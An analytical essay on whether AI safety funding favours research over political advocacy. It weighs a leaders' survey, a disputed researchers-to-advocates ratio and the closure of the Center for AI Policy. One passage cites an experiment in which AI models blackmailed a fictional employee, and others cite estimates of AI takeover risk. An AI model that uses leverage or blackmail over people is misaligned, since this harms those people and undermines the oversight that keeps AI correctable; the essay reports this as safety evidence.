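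Funders support some advocacy. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. The Future of Life Institute, a charity, pays people to make online content about AI safety. But the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't want to recommend work that would "foreseeably inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose overall effect was disputed. The panel had no veto, but some applicants that evaluators had recommended still didn't receive money through the fund, and its chief executive conceded that the process had caused confusion and delays.

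### What the field's leaders want more of

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees, 59 of whom let them publish their answers. Respondents could choose up to three of 14 areas that they thought most needed significantly more resources. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and America. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%, or about nine people.

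The leaders may still consider technical research important, because the question was about additional resources. A person who thinks research is essential but already well funded would choose something else. The leaders also mostly agreed that the field was short of talented people, not money. If so, a large grant for advocacy would achieve little until somebody trained the advocates.

On average, respondents wanted slightly less work on AI systems taking over (−0.14 on a scale from −2, much less, to +2, much more) and more work on people using AI to seize power (+0.78). Some of the advocacy they wanted may therefore have been about people seizing power rather than AI takeover, which complicates the case for more campaigning about extinction. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

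Critics objected to who was at the summit. One wrote that the organisers invited people partly because they held a particular set of views, gave them memos by prominent people who shared those views, and then presented their answers as what leaders in the field think. He guessed that this group accounted for about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another critic named five other groups with distinct views, including supporters of MIRI, supporters of PauseAI, academic AI researchers and people at Anthropic. An attendee thought that about half of the five were decently represented. An organiser replied that the event was meant for people concerned with existential risk, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

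The selection of respondents makes the survey a poor guide to the whole field, but it isn't clear which way it biases the result on advocacy. More respondents from PauseAI and MIRI would probably have strengthened the preference for advocacy, and more academics would probably have weakened it. The survey is better evidence that people established in the field, some of whom influence its funding, don't think its present division of labour is right.

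### Where the figure of 3.6 researchers comes from

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie uses the survey to support his argument in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, and also cites a ratio of 3.6 researchers to every advocate. The ratio comes from *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a 2025 series of posts by Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy.

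Green-Lowe counted 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. He searched organisations' websites and LinkedIn, treated titles such as "fellow" and "policy analyst" as research and titles such as "communications director" as advocacy, and divided managers and support staff between the two. He excluded technical researchers, government employees, most professors and anyone whose organisation mainly did field-building. He called the result approximate but was confident that the true ratio was between three and four.

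His decisions about whom to exclude affect the result:

| Change to the count | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| Include his own organisation's ten staff as advocates | 3.1 |
| Include Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 4.0 |
| Credit researchers for the advocacy they do part-time | about 2.8 |

Green-Lowe left out his own staff because he expected them to lose their jobs soon, and left out Epoch because it mostly studies trends in AI. The last row is his rough adjustment, which assumes that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as good at it as advocates. Researchers outnumber advocates in every version of the count. Others can't easily check it, because he shows his list only to selected people on request. He says that many organisations prefer to keep a low profile.

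Segerie in one place describes Green-Lowe's ratio as the ratio for AI safety in the United States, but Green-Lowe left out everyone doing technical work, and including them would make it much higher. Dickens also cites the ratio to show that advocacy is neglected. Since Segerie and Dickens both rely on Green-Lowe, they don't independently confirm the imbalance. McAleese's table is the only separate check here, and it gives a ratio of anywhere from two to five.

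### Whether the ratio is wrong

A ratio of 3.6 to 1 does not by itself show a mistake, since the engineers who design a bridge may outnumber the people who persuade a council to build it. Green-Lowe argues that advocacy is the central activity in AI governance and research only supports it, so extra research is worth little when few people are available to use it. He compares this with building houses, where one surveyor can be very useful to a thousand builders, but if only two people are building a house, neither should be a full-time surveyor.

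He has also described the value of the field's work as roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If each grew in proportion to its staff, an even split of a fixed number of people would be best. With his figures, the present split gives 202.5 × 55.75 ≈ 11,300, and an even split gives 129 × 129 ≈ 16,700, or 48% more.

The formula is too simple to settle the matter, but it helps show what the two sides disagree about. One point in favour of advocacy is that ideas last, so advocates can still use papers from 2023. But the tenth advocate to visit the same senator may achieve little. Segerie doubts that extra visits lose their value quickly, because he thinks politicians need to hear the same message many times. He wants about one advocate per researcher in American AI governance, or perhaps even three, which would probably benefit his own think tank,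 as would his request that funders stop rejecting projects merely because someone else is already doing similar work.

By Green-Lowe's figures, about 147 more advocates would bring the ratio of advocates to researchers to one to one, without anyone having to stop doing research. At $300,000 each per year, including travel and an office, they would cost $44 million a year, or about 2.4% of what funders expect to give in 2026. The $300,000 is an assumption, but the money would be available even at twice that cost. Finding 147 people who understand AI, get on with politicians and can be trusted not to make things worse would be much harder than funding them.

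People who are wary of advocacy mostly worry about that last condition. Bad advocacy can do lasting damage by tying AI safety to one political party or persuading legislators to pass a poor law that is hard to change. A wasted research grant usually just produces a paper nobody reads. Segerie reports that the policy writer Dean Ball fears this kind of premature rule and prefers light regulation. Another critic, Richard Ngo, thinks that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can lead people to join the race to build AI, and gives the founding of OpenAI as an example.

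Dickens accepts that talking about the importance of AI has encouraged people to build it, but he thinks campaigners can avoid this by talking about its dangers instead. He thinks laws change often enough that a weak first one isn't a disaster, and his reading of past cases suggested that weak rules led to stronger ones more often than to fatigue. He also found that peaceful protests tended to increase public support. But he had no background in policy and only three months for the whole report. He concedes that some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and says he doesn't understand why and may be missing something important.

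His answer is weakest on political parties. It is easier to amend a law than to make voters forget which party they associate with an issue. Advocates can reduce the risk of AI becoming a partisan issue by finding supporters in both parties before they propose anything, as Green-Lowe advised. Keeping quiet won't remove that risk, because politicians are already arguing about AI and the companies have their own lobbyists.

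The other objection is that the research is unfinished. Segerie argues that companies and governments are ignoring many cheap precautions that experts already recommend, so a shortage of ideas can't be holding them back. One reader of his post doubted that these precautions were enough, and another pointed out that AI systems able to keep learning after release could make many of today's safety tests obsolete. Segerie replied that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but that enforcing today's precautions would at least show whether they work.

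Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research first estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carried on roughly as it was, and at 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He later raised the second figure to about 19%, in connection with AI 2040, which means the agreement would remove 58% of the risk rather than 84%. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that each side has a point, because political will would remove most of the risk and almost anyone would still find the remaining 19% intolerable. Much of the agreement's benefit would come from giving researchers time to make AI safe, so it would achieve less if too few people were doing that research.

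Research can also persuade people. Segerie shows policymakers an experiment in which AI models blackmailed a fictional employee, because he thinks it is the best demonstration that frontier models could be dangerous. He concedes that Claude Mythos may have done more to alert politicians to cyberattacks than all the campaign groups combined. However, many of the people he met after its release still thought it was hype, and those who took it seriously worried only about hacking. A good demonstration seems to need someone to explain it in person, which is a reason to hire some advocates who understand the research well.

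### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, Green-Lowe's organisation, lobbied Congress for two years and closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. It had about ten staff near the end. Unlike most groups in Washington, it openly asked for strong laws to prevent an AI catastrophe, and it drafted a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI to obtain a licence. It held eight briefings and 406 meetings with congressional staff. Three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, but Congress passed none of the strong legislation the Center wanted.

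People who think advocacy is underfunded often cite the Center's closure. Segerie calls its strategy sound and its numbers impressive. He suspects that funders find a new research group easier to support than a new advocacy group, but says he doesn't know their reasons, which may have been good. Former staff blame both the funders and the Center. They think it hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and never agreed on a clear direction. Two members of the founding team left early.

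The number of meetings isn't obviously impressive either. Ten people working for two years would each average about 20 meetings a year. ControlAI later reached over 100 members of Congress and staff in nine months with little more than one employee. The comparison is unfair to the Center, because it had fewer than ten staff for some of that time and also wrote reports, drafted laws and organised events. But a funder who wanted meetings with politicians could reasonably have looked for a cheaper way to get them.

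Funders did support some advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the Center more than once. Coefficient, under its old name, recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on a wider range of AI issues than the Center does. These decisions are consistent with funders wanting better or less blunt advocacy rather than less advocacy. The tax rules on lobbying may also have affected funders' decisions.

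The closure does show how fragile an organisation is when it depends on a few donors. MIRI's 2025 appeal raised little more than half of its target, but with the matching grant it probably began 2026 with more than $13 million, enough for about 20 months. Its reserves allowed it to keep operating after a disappointing year, whereas the Center for AI Policy had to close. An advocacy group needs financial security more than most organisations do, because its best opportunity may come suddenly, after an accident, and its relationships with politicians will be of little use if it closed the year before.

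One closure isn't enough to show whether funders hold advocates to a higher standard than researchers. That would require comparing the Center with research groups that had made similar mistakes and applied to the same funders. Only the funders have those applications, but they could publish their rejection rates for advocacy and research groups without naming any applicants.
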